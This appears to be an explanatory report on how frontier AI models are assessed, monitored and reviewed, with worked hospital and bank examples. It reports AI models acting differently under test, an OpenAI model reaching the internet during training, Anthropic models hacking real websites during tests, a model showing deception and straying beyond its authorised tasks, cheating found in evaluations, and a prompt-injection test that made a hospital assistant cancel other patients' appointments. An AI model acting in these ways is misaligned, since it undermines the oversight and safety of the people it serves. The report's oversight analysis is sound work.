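In an article, cheema objects that the system card includes little or nothing about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The direction of the change matters as much as its size. A model might behave better because it suspects a test, behave worse because it thinks a simulation has no consequences, or hide an ability. A bank that knows only the 43% figure cannot tell whether the audit made the model look safer or more dangerous than it is. Anthropic could help by publishing the ordinary audit results alongside results obtained with the model's internal signals of test awareness suppressed.

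### NIST's study of monitoring

Evidence from real use avoids some of these problems, but organisations find it hard to collect. Rao, Keller and colleagues describe these difficulties in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4, March 2026), a report for NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They argue that tests in controlled settings cannot reproduce the variety of real use, and that a model may respond differently to the same input on different occasions.

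The centre held three online workshops in April and May 2025. One had 33 specialists from federal agencies, another had 26 experts from universities, companies and civil society, and the third, held with NIST's AI Consortium, had 157 participants. The report puts the total at over 250, but these figures add up to 216. The staff also reviewed 87 papers that described monitoring in practice or offered ways to measure systems in use. They sorted participants' remarks and extracts from the papers into six categories of monitoring. The table applies these categories to the hospital's assistant.

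| Category | What the organisation checks | Example at the hospital | Difficulty the report describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Share of urgent messages it misses | Too few reliable correct answers to compare with |
| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent | Slow or failed replies | Logs spread across separate systems |
| Human factors | How people and the system affect each other | Planted errors that nurses catch | Little research on how users change their behaviour |
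| Security | Attacks and misuse | Attempts to get another patient's records | Models that may act differently when someone is watching |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and rules | Whether its records meet privacy law | Complicated and changing rules |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people and society | Whether some groups of patients wait longer | Harm too widely spread to show up in single incidents |

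Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature, and security a smaller share. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors.

### What gets in the way

Participants lacked trusted standards for monitoring and were often unsure what to monitor or how to respond to odd results. It can also take a long time to learn whether an answer was right. The bank may not discover that the assistant gave bad advice about a dispute until the customer complains six weeks later, and many customers never complain. Participants wanted organisations to establish a baseline and decide in advance how large a deviation from it should prompt a review. Monitoring could then start a triggered assessment.

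Different organizations may hold parts of the record of a single conversation. In the bank's case, the developer might hold the model's log, the bank might hold the filter's log, and a payments contractor might hold the look-up tool's log. If the assistant shows a customer the wrong transactions, the bank needs all three logs, with matching times, to find out which part failed. Employers cannot see any record of some uses, such as work questions that staff send to an AI service through their personal accounts.

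Developers and the customers who deploy their models also share too little information. A developer knows how people use its model in a customer's product only if the customer monitors that use and reports what it learns. The customer often knows little about the model's data and components. Privacy law or a contract may prevent either from sharing logs, and both may want to protect trade secrets or avoid blame for an incident. Public databases of AI incidents use different criteria, and one participant complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage.

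Monitoring also costs money and staff time. A system that OpenAI introduced in August 2026 adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The hospital's main cost would be labour. If its assistant drafts 1,000 replies a day, a senior nurse would need an hour a day to recheck a random 2% of them at three minutes each. Participants also had trouble hiring people who understood AI well enough to choose what to monitor. Asking users for feedback is cheaper, but people tend to ignore surveys unless they are unhappy.

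Rao and colleagues did not test any monitoring methods or rank the difficulties by importance, and the workshops took place about a year and a half ago. Their report describes what practitioners find hard but gives little evidence on which solutions work. It also doesn't settle when to monitor. Participants asked whether to go by dates or events, and one asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" NIST's *New Report*, the announcement that accompanied the publication, still lists how often to monitor as an open question. The hospital could count missed urgent messages every day and test the nurses' attention with planted errors every three months, since NIST's cyber guidance allows the frequency to vary.

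### Problems before public release

Monitoring that begins at public release may start too late, because the developer's own staff and systems use the model first. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for long periods. When some employees were given access, internal use revealed unwanted behaviour that the company's tests had missed. Individual steps could look acceptable even when the whole sequence was not. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added monitoring that follows a task from beginning to end. When it replayed some of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. These replays are weaker evidence of how well the safeguards would catch failures the company has not yet seen.

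On 20 September 2026 another OpenAI model gained limited internet access while still in training. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Only the second assumption held. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that the company's monitors detected the access. OpenAI stopped the training run, then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

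During the pause, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. In October it said that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). By 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company required a model and its safeguards to pass one safety review before moving from research to use by employees and another before public release. It also examines alerts from internal use before releasing a model.

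Neither episode involved a public release, so a rule that started assessment at release would have missed both. Laws written around releases may miss such cases too. In September, a stated assumption failed and this reopened the safety question, much as supporters of expiring assurance recommend.

Incidents can also change a developer's overall view of risk. On 1 September, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk due to misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It said recent disclosures of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain.

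### Why test before release

OpenAI still calls testing before release essential, despite the failures its tests missed. Monitoring can find a problem only after the model has exposed somebody to it. Suppose the bank's assistant makes a particular mistake once in 2,000 conversations, handles 5,000 conversations a day, and runs for four days before anyone notices. The mistake will affect about ten customers. The bank can refund them if the assistant charged a wrong fee, but it cannot take back account details that the assistant gave to strangers. A test with 3,000 suitable conversations before launch would have had about a 78% chance of finding the mistake.

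Testing matters even more for downloadable models, which one workshop participant called "impossible to retract". Testers can also look for dangerous abilities that no user has tried yet, in a closed setting where a successful attempt harms nobody.

A staged release exposes fewer people to mistakes while still providing evidence from real use, but the evidence takes longer to collect. If the bank first offered the assistant to 5% of its customers, the assistant would handle about 250 conversations a day, and the mistake would appear about once every eight days. The bank would have to run the trial for weeks to have a good chance of seeing it.

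| Risk | Testing before release | Monitoring in use |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous ability that experts anticipate | Can find it, if testers bring out the model's full ability | Shows only what users attempt |
| A common error on expected tasks | Can find it cheaply | Can find it, but users meet it first |
| A rare error | Usually misses it without thousands of trials | Can find it, if someone recognises the error |
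| An unexpected use | Usually misses it | Can find it, if the logs show what people ask |
| Staff who stop checking the model's work | Misses a decline that begins after launch | Can find it, if the organisation tests staff too |
| Misuse | Shows how well safeguards resist known attacks | Can catch attacks on a hosted service, but not on downloaded copies |
| Better behaviour under test | Needs experiments that change what the model believes | Can reveal it, unless the model also detects the monitoring |

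The hardest case is a rare failure that does permanent harm in a model that behaves better when it detects signs of testing. Testers will probably miss the failure, and monitoring may reveal it only after the harm has occurred. The bank's best protection is still to limit what the assistant can access, especially where the bank could not undo the damage.

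## Can assessment keep up with the pace of releases?

A developer can test a new model before the public sees it. Outside reviewers usually start later, and a bank or hospital may start only when its provider announces a replacement for the model it uses. In 2026 the leading companies have released stronger models every two or three months, so each group has little time for its assessment.

### How quickly models change

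| Anthropic's most capable announced models | Date in 2026 | Time since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early February | |
| Claude Mythos Preview, for selected organisations | 7 April | About two months |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | 63 days |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | 84 days |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | November | Two to three months |

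OpenAI has released models at a similar pace. It launched GPT-5.6 publicly on 9 July (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*), followed by GPT-6 Astra and then, in mid-November, GPT-6.2 Astra. The three releases were an average of about nine weeks apart.

When a provider releases a new model, deployers can keep using the version they have assessed until the provider withdraws it. This gives them more time than the table suggests, though not always much more. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its API in July 2025, less than five months after releasing it.

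Government procedures can take up much of the time between releases. For example, FedRAMP's notice period for a transformative change is six weeks, two-thirds of the time between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.

### How long assessment takes

Some outside tests fit easily between releases. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1 and published its summary on 1 September, the same day as the model's system card. But METR called the assessment preliminary and ran only a few tests itself. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary.

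Fuller reviews take about a month or longer. METR published its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 on 12 March, 29 days after the date of the report. The previous summer, Anthropic (2025) finished the main draft of a pilot report on Opus 4 and 4.1 on 20 August. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is dated 28 October, 69 days later, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the meantime. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the AI agents that four participating companies use internally. The assessment period ended on 16 March and the report came out on 19 May, six weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

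Anthropic's own assessments appear much sooner, so the longest delays are in the independent checks. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Mythos Preview is dated 7 April, the day the company announced the model. Between full Risk Reports, Anthropic also uses system cards, such as the one for Opus 4.8, to explain whether a new model changes its latest analysis.

A later review can be more accurate because more evidence is available. On 8 May, METR (2026) published its review of the conclusions about automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. Anthropic had concluded that there was a very low risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research in any field. METR found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". On that evidence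 alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because further tests had since shown the model's limits and nobody had reported it automating a key field. But by the time METR published its review, Mythos Preview had been in use outside Anthropic for a month, so Opus 4.6 was no longer the company's strongest model.

One way to reduce the delay is to assess future models in advance. In its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic argued that the report's conclusion would also apply to later models within a stated scope. Reviewers could then just check whether a new model fell within that scope. This could save a lot of work on small improvements, but it would help much less with a jump like the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

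### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out on 14 August and covered the company's models as of 15 July. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's rules allow a gap of up to a month, and that this would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long.

The report also covers two unreleased models. Model 1 is broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that employees used both heavily for coding, agentic work and data generation. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2 and told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions for internal use. A list of public releases therefore understates how many models need assessment.

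Model 2 looked much better than Mythos 5 on one of Anthropic's measurements and only slightly better on another. *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故* (吕, 2026) describes an internal test of 449 research problems from the company's own work. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic estimated that a system able to replace its technical staff would score at least 85%. With 449 problems, two equally good models would typically differ by about three points, so the drop from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 could be chance, but Model 2's 12.5-point lead over Mythos 5 almost certainly is not. On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's general capability index, Model 2 was only about 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5. Mowshowitz equates that with about a month of progress and guesses that Anthropic built the model mainly for internal work. A trigger based only on the index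 could have missed a large improvement in research, the ability that matters most for AI that speeds up its own development.

Anthropic concluded that the risk from automated research was low and that its models had not reached the early-warning threshold in its policy. According to Cotra's summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the threshold is reached only if Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the work. The use of AI in research, rather than more computing power or other inputs, must also be a plausible cause of that acceleration. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The company was less confident than in earlier reports because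 its most concrete tests could "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

### METR's answer in November

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed on 5 November. METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

A doubling in the pace of progress is hard to notice as it happens. Suppose a capability index has been rising by 10 points a year, and on 1 January the pace doubles to 20. If a company measures the gain over the past twelve months, it will find a gain of 15 points on 1 July, only 1.5 times the old rate, and won't see the full doubling until the following January. If it measures over the past three months instead, it will see the full doubling on 1 April, as a gain of 5 points rather than 2.5. But if each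 score has a typical error of 1.5 points, the difference between two scores has a typical error of about 2.1, nearly as large as the extra 2.5 points the company is trying to detect.

METR's estimate is similarly uncertain. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published with the review, examines how much AI was speeding up the company's work. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's central estimate as roughly twice the earlier rate of progress, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, which spans the threshold. The estimate also depends on which models are counted. It was about 1.7 times in a system card for one of Anthropic's smaller Haiku models and rose to about 1.9 times when the newest internal models were included.

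The review of the July models appeared after Anthropic had moved on, as this timeline shows.

| Date in 2026 | Days after 15 July | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | 30 | Anthropic publishes the Risk Report |
| 1 September | 48 | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 appear |
| Late September | About 75 | Opus 5.5's system card estimates a speed-up of at least 1.5 times |
| 20 October | 97 | METR staff publish a review of the section on misalignment |
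| Early November | About 110 | Anthropic tells investors that it may soon meet the threshold |
| 5 November | 113 | METR publishes its review of the section on automated research |

Opus 5 also came out during this period. At twice the old pace, progress that used to take about seven and a half months takes 113 days.

Anthropic said in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic had already met it. The definition includes a doubling that the company expects, so Anthropic can decide without waiting for a full year of data.

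Outsiders can check only part of the argument. METR received extensive internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. For the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions. The lighter review still took 67 days from the report's publication, compared with 83 for the deeper one, so using less evidence did not save much time.

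A slow report can still reveal problems that quick model tests miss. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* draws on the August report to describe a setting that, for outside contractors, switched off the filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons. The fault lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. 吕 adds that the same setting switched off logging, so normal monitoring did not detect the fault, and that a later review found no evidence of misuse. Anthropic released several models during those eleven months, but testing each one faster would not have helped, because the fault was in the service around the models.

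### Tests that delayed a release

Developers sometimes wait for assessment. Before GPT-5.6's public launch, OpenAI gave only trusted partners access at the US government's request, so that officials could assess the model's abilities. Hiscott and colleagues note that the government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their hacking abilities. In August, according to Axios, OpenAI slowed the release of its forthcoming Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities.

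In September OpenAI went further and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so its customers waited roughly two to six weeks longer than planned for a new flagship.

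On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay to the company's latest model. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted better safeguards against misuse and unauthorised actions, such as hacking. The company also limited its employees' use of the model and said it might extend the delay in January. Staff from METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture now work inside Anthropic with "employee-like access" to its models. They could start assessing a model while Anthropic is still developing it, which may shorten the delays seen with the August report.

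These cases show that test results can change a release date, even when the delay is expensive. They are weaker evidence that assessment controls the pace of development. Apart from the government's requests, the companies decided when to wait and when they had done enough. A company can also use a model it withholds from customers to build the next one. An analyst known as ChrisGPT told Axios in August that if other companies slowed down and Anthropic did not pause internally, Anthropic would probably reach human-level general AI first. In November, Anthropic announced limits on employee use that partly address this objection.

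### Waiting before a model helps build the next

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes a law that would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model internally to help build its successor. Anthropic is starting with a voluntary trial of two weeks.

The two-week trial allows ten business days, the same time METR had with Mythos 5.1, which is enough for a preliminary test but little more. A 60-day wait would have been long enough for METR's review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report. A 90-day wait would also have covered both reviews of the August report, but only if reviewers had received their material on the first day.

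The wait would slow development by less than its full length, because researchers could keep working with the older model. If the new model makes them s times as fast, a wait of W days delays its successor by W × (1 − 1/s) days, provided they don't finish the successor during the wait. For example, suppose the successor would take 120 days with the older model and 60 with the new one. After a 60-day wait the researchers are halfway through, and they finish the other half in 30 days with the new model. The project takes 90 days instead of 60, a delay of 30. If the new model made them only 25% faster, the same wait would cause a 12-day delay. The delay would therefore be longest for the models that speed up research most, which are also the ones where assessment matters most.

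Companies would still lose money while they waited. Amodei describes Anthropic's existing delays as costly, and developers pay for computers and staff whether or not a model is on sale. A company that waits alone also risks losing customers to competitors. A US law would remove that disadvantage among American developers, but it would not necessarily bind foreign ones. On the day Anthropic published its August report, the Chinese developer Zhipu released GLM-5.3, an open model that 吕 describes as close to Fable 5 in coding and agent work. How much a wait would help foreign competitors depends partly on whether they can build much stronger models themselves or mainly follow the leaders.

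David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term describes rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. The waiting period would fall mainly on the leading companies, including Anthropic, because small developers rarely have a much stronger model than anyone else. The objection has more force against the plan's mandatory outside testing and evaluators inside companies, which a large company can afford more easily. Large companies might also influence which models count as "much stronger". Johnson reports that Amodei would let a federal centre decide when a pause is warranted. That would reduce the companies' influence, provided the centre had its own experts and could see the evidence Anthropic withheld from METR's readers.

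### What automated testing can speed up

Running a test is usually the easiest part of an assessment to automate. Suppose a developer gives a model one attempt at each of 449 research problems, with a limit of 10 million tokens per attempt. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the test costs at most $44,900, or $224,500 with five attempts at each problem. The attempts can run in parallel, so the developer could have results within days.

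Reading the results takes longer. If an expert needs two hours to check each attempt, the first 449 would take 898 hours, or more than 22 working weeks. AI can do some of this reading. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a pre-release evaluation of GPT-5 in which an AI reviewer examined the model's reasoning, detected many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming. METR still needed people at OpenAI to answer a checklist of questions, because METR could not tell from the transcripts alone whether the results were misleading. It expected to need considerable further work as models improved.

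AI can also criticise a written safety argument. Anthropic's August report includes Claude's review of the company's misalignment assessment. Mowshowitz says he shares Claude's concern that developers may end up shaping a model to do well on the alignment tests they know they will run. A review like this is quick, but it is not independent when a company uses its own model to check its own argument.

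People also have to supervise the tests, because running more of them unwatched can add to the danger they are supposed to measure. In 2026 some of Anthropic's models reached the live internet during tests and hacked real websites. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic discovered this only when it checked old records after similar problems at OpenAI. In a letter to the company, the office of US Rep. Casar referred to a review of 141,006 test runs and asked whether the three incidents found were the only ones.

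Writing harder tests may be the slowest part. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. To judge how difficult a task is, evaluators often pay skilled people to do it, which is called baselining. If 50 tasks each take 40 hours, and three people attempt each one, baselining takes 6,000 hours and costs $600,000 at $100 an hour. More people can work on separate tasks at the same time, but they can't make a single long task much shorter without changing what it measures. A project that takes one expert three months takes longer to baseline than Anthropic took to replace Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. Evaluators therefore have to start on such tests well before they know which model they will test.

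## What a combined scheme would require

Scheduled reviews, triggered assessments and continuous monitoring miss different problems, so an organisation that relies on an AI model has good reason to use all three. They can share most of their components, and developers and deployers need largely the same ones.

### The parts and why each is there

The scheme starts with a record of the exact model and configuration assessed. Without it, nobody can tell whether an old test result still applies to the system in use. The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) covers part of this. According to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025), developers should publish cryptographic hashes of a model's components and keep an accessible log of changes to its instructions. A hash is a short code calculated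 from a file, and it changes if the file changes. A hospital that runs a downloaded model can calculate the hash itself, but one that uses a hosted model has to rely on what the supplier reports.

The record goes out of date unless the people who change the system notify those who rely on it. Advance notice is best because it lets the deployer finish testing before anyone uses the new version. To detect unannounced changes, the deployer needs monitoring signals. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* lists many for hospitals, including error rates for different groups of patients, how often staff override the system, and shifts in the mix of patients.

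To save time, most triggers should start a short retest, with a full assessment only if the retest finds a problem. Under the EU Code, reproduced in *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a developer can treat a new model as similarly safe for a particular risk if its scores on light benchmarks are no more than negligibly higher than those of one already assessed, and nothing else suggests a greater risk. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for full evaluations of most systemic risks.

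An expiry date forces a review even when nobody has noticed a reason for one. The University of Pennsylvania Health System uses an algorithm to predict which cancer patients may soon die, so that doctors remember to discuss the patients' wishes with them. A routine check found that the algorithm had got seven percentage points worse during the covid-19 pandemic, according to KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money*. By then it had failed to prompt hundreds of these conversations. A trigger based on software updates would probably not have helped, because the pandemic had changed the patients and their care.

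Somebody must also have the authority to restrict or withdraw the system at any hour. Srivastava multiplies the chances that staff detect a failure, act in time and contain it. If these are 90%, 50% and 80%, staff stop 36% of failures. If the only manager who may switch the system off works office hours, and the chance of acting in time falls to 20%, staff stop about 14%. Some deployers use this authority. ICT&health's *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (2026) reported in November that a US healthcare organisation had blocked a tool for clinical decisions after discovering that a physician had entered information from more than 100 patient records.

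A table of triggers connects these parts. The organisation should agree on the table in advance and include a number wherever people might later argue about how large something is. One possible version is below.

| Event | What the developer does | What the deployer does |
|---|---|---|
| New model or version | Full assessment before staff use it, and another check before release | Short retest before switching, and a full assessment if any result passes a preset limit |
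| Change to instructions, filters, precision or serving software | Short retest and an entry in a log that customers can read | Short retest after a notice or a monitoring alarm |
| Fine-tuning | Short retest of refusals, with some prompts that resemble the training data | The same, if the deployer did the training |
| New tool, new permission or tenfold rise in the token limit | Capability tests under the new conditions | Full assessment of everything the system can now reach, before connecting it |
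| Small changes that together pass a preset limit | Full assessment | Full assessment |
| Serious incident or near miss | Investigation, and a warning to every customer with the same version | Restriction of the affected function that day, then an assessment |
| Credible outside report of a new ability | The reported test, on current and older models | Removal of any access that makes the ability dangerous, then a request for the developer's results |
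| Expiry date | No wider use until renewal | Permission to operate lapses |

Srivastava suggests that, for the systems that most need watching, software should check the signals daily, a person should review them weekly and staff should retest the safeguards monthly. For the systems that need it least, the software checks would be monthly, and the reviews and retests yearly. These intervals are illustrative defaults, not results from data.

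### How long a change waits

Suppose an organisation reviews a system every T days and changes arrive evenly over time. The wait for the next review then ranges from almost T days to almost none, depending on when the change is made, and averages T/2. That is about 182 days for yearly reviews and 46 for quarterly ones.

Now suppose triggers catch a share q of the changes, and a retest takes d days. The changes they catch wait d days, and the rest still wait T/2 on average:

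average wait = qd + (1 − q)T/2

If triggers catch 80% of changes, retests take 14 days and reviews are quarterly, the average wait is 0.8 × 14 + 0.2 × 46, or about 20 days. The next table gives the average wait in days for other combinations, with the same 14-day retest.

| Reviews | No triggers | Triggers catch 50% | Triggers catch 80% | Triggers catch 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 182 | 98 | 48 | 22 |
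| Quarterly | 46 | 30 | 20 | 16 |
| Monthly | 15 | 15 | 14 | 14 |

Yearly reviews with very good triggers are almost as fast as quarterly reviews with fairly good ones, so a deployer whose supplier gives reliable notice can review less often. The monthly row hardly changes because triggers save time only if a retest takes less than T/2.

Monitoring raises q, the share of changes that triggers catch. If the supplier's notices cover 60% of changes and monitoring detects half of the others, triggers catch 80%. Early notice helps even more. If the deployer learns of half of the caught changes soon enough to finish retesting before the switch, there is no wait for those changes, and the average wait with quarterly reviews falls from 20 days to 15.

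If a developer spends 20 business days (28 calendar days) on each triggered assessment, catches 80% of changes and reviews everything every six months, the average wait is 41 days. That is about two-thirds of the time between Claude Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.

These averages treat all changes as equally serious. If a change that triggers miss does ten times as much harm per day as one they catch, weighting by harm raises the average wait in the quarterly example from 20 days to 37. An organisation should therefore check which changes its triggers miss as well as how many.

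The formula also ignores false alarms, which delay retests. A team that does one 14-day retest at a time can finish 26 a year. If its triggers go off 40 times in a year, 14 retests will still be waiting at the end, and finishing them will take more than six months.

Abilities that nobody tests for are the most serious omission, because the formula is accurate only if each review finds every problem. If a quarterly review has a 50% chance of detecting a problem, the average wait rises from 46 days to 137, since on average one review misses it first. If no test covers the problem, the wait lasts until somebody reports it or is harmed by it.

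### One hospital, one year

Suppose the hospital whose assistant drafts replies to patients now runs the combined scheme. Reviews finish on the first day of each quarter, and the hospital's permission to use the assistant expires on the same dates. The hospital still accepts that the assistant may miss up to 5% of urgent messages.

On 10 February the supplier lowers the model's reasoning effort to save money. The version number stays the same, and the contract requires notice only of new models, so the supplier doesn't tell the hospital. The hospital's weekly comparison of answers fails to detect the change once, then raises an alarm on 20 February. A short retest finished on 24 February shows that the assistant now misses 21 of 300 urgent messages, or 7%. Nurses sort the messages themselves until the supplier restores the old setting. With scheduled reviews alone, the hospital would have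 found the problem on 1 April.

In May the hospital wants the assistant to book and cancel appointments. Because the hospital plans this change itself, it can assess the new tool before any patient uses it. Testers hide instructions in messages, and in 4 of 60 attempts the assistant cancels another patient's appointment. Monitoring could have revealed this flaw only after somebody lost an appointment. The hospital sets the booking server to refuse requests about anyone except the logged-in patient. None of 300 further attempts succeeds, which puts the true success rate below 1% with 95% confidence.

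In July the hospital fine-tunes the model on nurses' past replies. The new version gives harmful answers to 2 of 50 test requests, below the 7 that would start an investigation. It misses 12 of 300 urgent messages, or 4%. The hospital puts it into service on 1 August. The monitoring figures improve because nurses correct fewer drafts.

The October review uses 1,000 urgent messages and separates them by the patient's age. The assistant misses 16 of the 800 from younger patients and 24 of the 200 from patients over 75. Its overall miss rate is still 4%, but for older patients it is 12%. The trigger worked, but the short retest was too small and too general to reveal this difference. On 1 October, after 61 days, the hospital starts sending older patients' messages straight to a nurse.

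On 10 November, university researchers report that the model can break into a common type of appointment software if it has a booking tool. The hospital's rule about logged-in patients doesn't prevent this, because the attack takes over the server that enforces the rule. Monitoring has not detected the problem, because no patient has tried the attack. The model had this ability on 1 January, and three more reviews missed it because none included a suitable test. The hospital disconnects the booking tool that afternoon and asks the supplier for its own results.

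The four problems went unnoticed for 14, 0, 61 and 313 days, an average of 97. Without the untested ability, which went unnoticed for 313 days, the average is 25, close to the formula's 20. That ability was dangerous only after the hospital connected the booking tool, so a stricter limit on what the assistant could reach would have helped more than another review.

### Who should do what

Participants in the NIST workshops described by Rao and colleagues were still asking who should monitor AI systems and who should fix the problems it reveals. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* recommends explicitly dividing monitoring between provider and deployer through purchasing and governance arrangements. A fuller division might look like this:

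| Party | Main duties | What it lacks today |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Assess models before internal use and before release; log and announce changes; run new tests on old models; keep old versions available while customers retest | Hard enough tests for its best models; knowledge of how customers use them; an incentive to class a doubtful change as material |
| Deployer | Keep the configuration record; limit what the system can reach; test its own use; monitor how staff use the system | Reliable notice; comparable capability scores for each version; trained staff |
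| Auditor | Check that the tested model is the one in service; re-examine changes that the developer called minor; test the alarms | Continuous access; income that does not depend on the developer; an agreed definition of a material change |
| Government | Require notice and a fixed baseline for measuring change; oversee auditors; pass on warnings about incidents | The test results behind developers' summaries; technical staff |

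A deployer also has to divide the work internally. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) describes organisations that make a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional jointly responsible for each model. Shared responsibility is sensible for monitoring, but one of them should be able to switch the system off without the others' agreement.

Auditors need both access and independence. Under the EU Code, developers should give outside evaluators enough time, computing power and staff support and, where appropriate, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests 20 business days, twice what METR had with Mythos 5.1. Developers may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without permission. But a developer that searches early and finds no qualified evaluator can proceed without one, as long as it allows for the extra uncertainty. Developers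 could use that exception often while qualified evaluators are scarce.

Brundage and colleagues note that auditing rules in other fields often treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's income as a threat to independence. An auditor whose clients all paid the same amount would need at least seven to stay below 15%. If the EU Code's safety chapter covers as few companies as its drafters expected, several competing auditors could not all meet that limit by auditing only frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues suggest a higher limit or additional clients outside that group. They also want a body to inspect the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States. The government would approve its standards, but the body would be a non-profit so that it could move faster than a ministry.

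### Staff, money and time

Stanford Health Care spent 115 hours auditing two AI models for fairness and reliability, according to KFF Health News. The audits took eight to ten months, so people worked on them for only about three hours a week on average. If each retest took eight months, a hospital would wait longer for results than the six months an average change waits for a yearly review. The hospital might gain more from arranging data access and staff in advance than from hiring more people.

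At Stanford's rate of about 57 hours per model, four full assessments a year would take the example hospital 230 hours. Six ten-hour retests would add 60 hours, a weekly one-hour meeting of three people would add 156, and rechecking drafts for an hour a day would add 365. The total for one assistant is 811 hours, or roughly half of one person's working year. A hospital with ten such tools would need about five full-time staff.

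*FLARE* (2026) gives a comparable estimate for a model that a Canadian hospital runs itself to help detect strokes. Cloud computing and one engineer would cost about 188,000 Canadian dollars a year. This estimate covers running and retraining the model as well as monitoring it, and assumes that one engineer is enough.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of running benchmarks had stayed level or risen, even though the price of any given level of performance had fallen sharply. Evaluators want to test the best models, which are larger and reason for longer. The programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified can cost thousands of dollars to run on a single model. A developer that ran a $3,000 benchmark after each of 200 small updates a year would spend $600,000, about the upper estimate for a basic outside audit.

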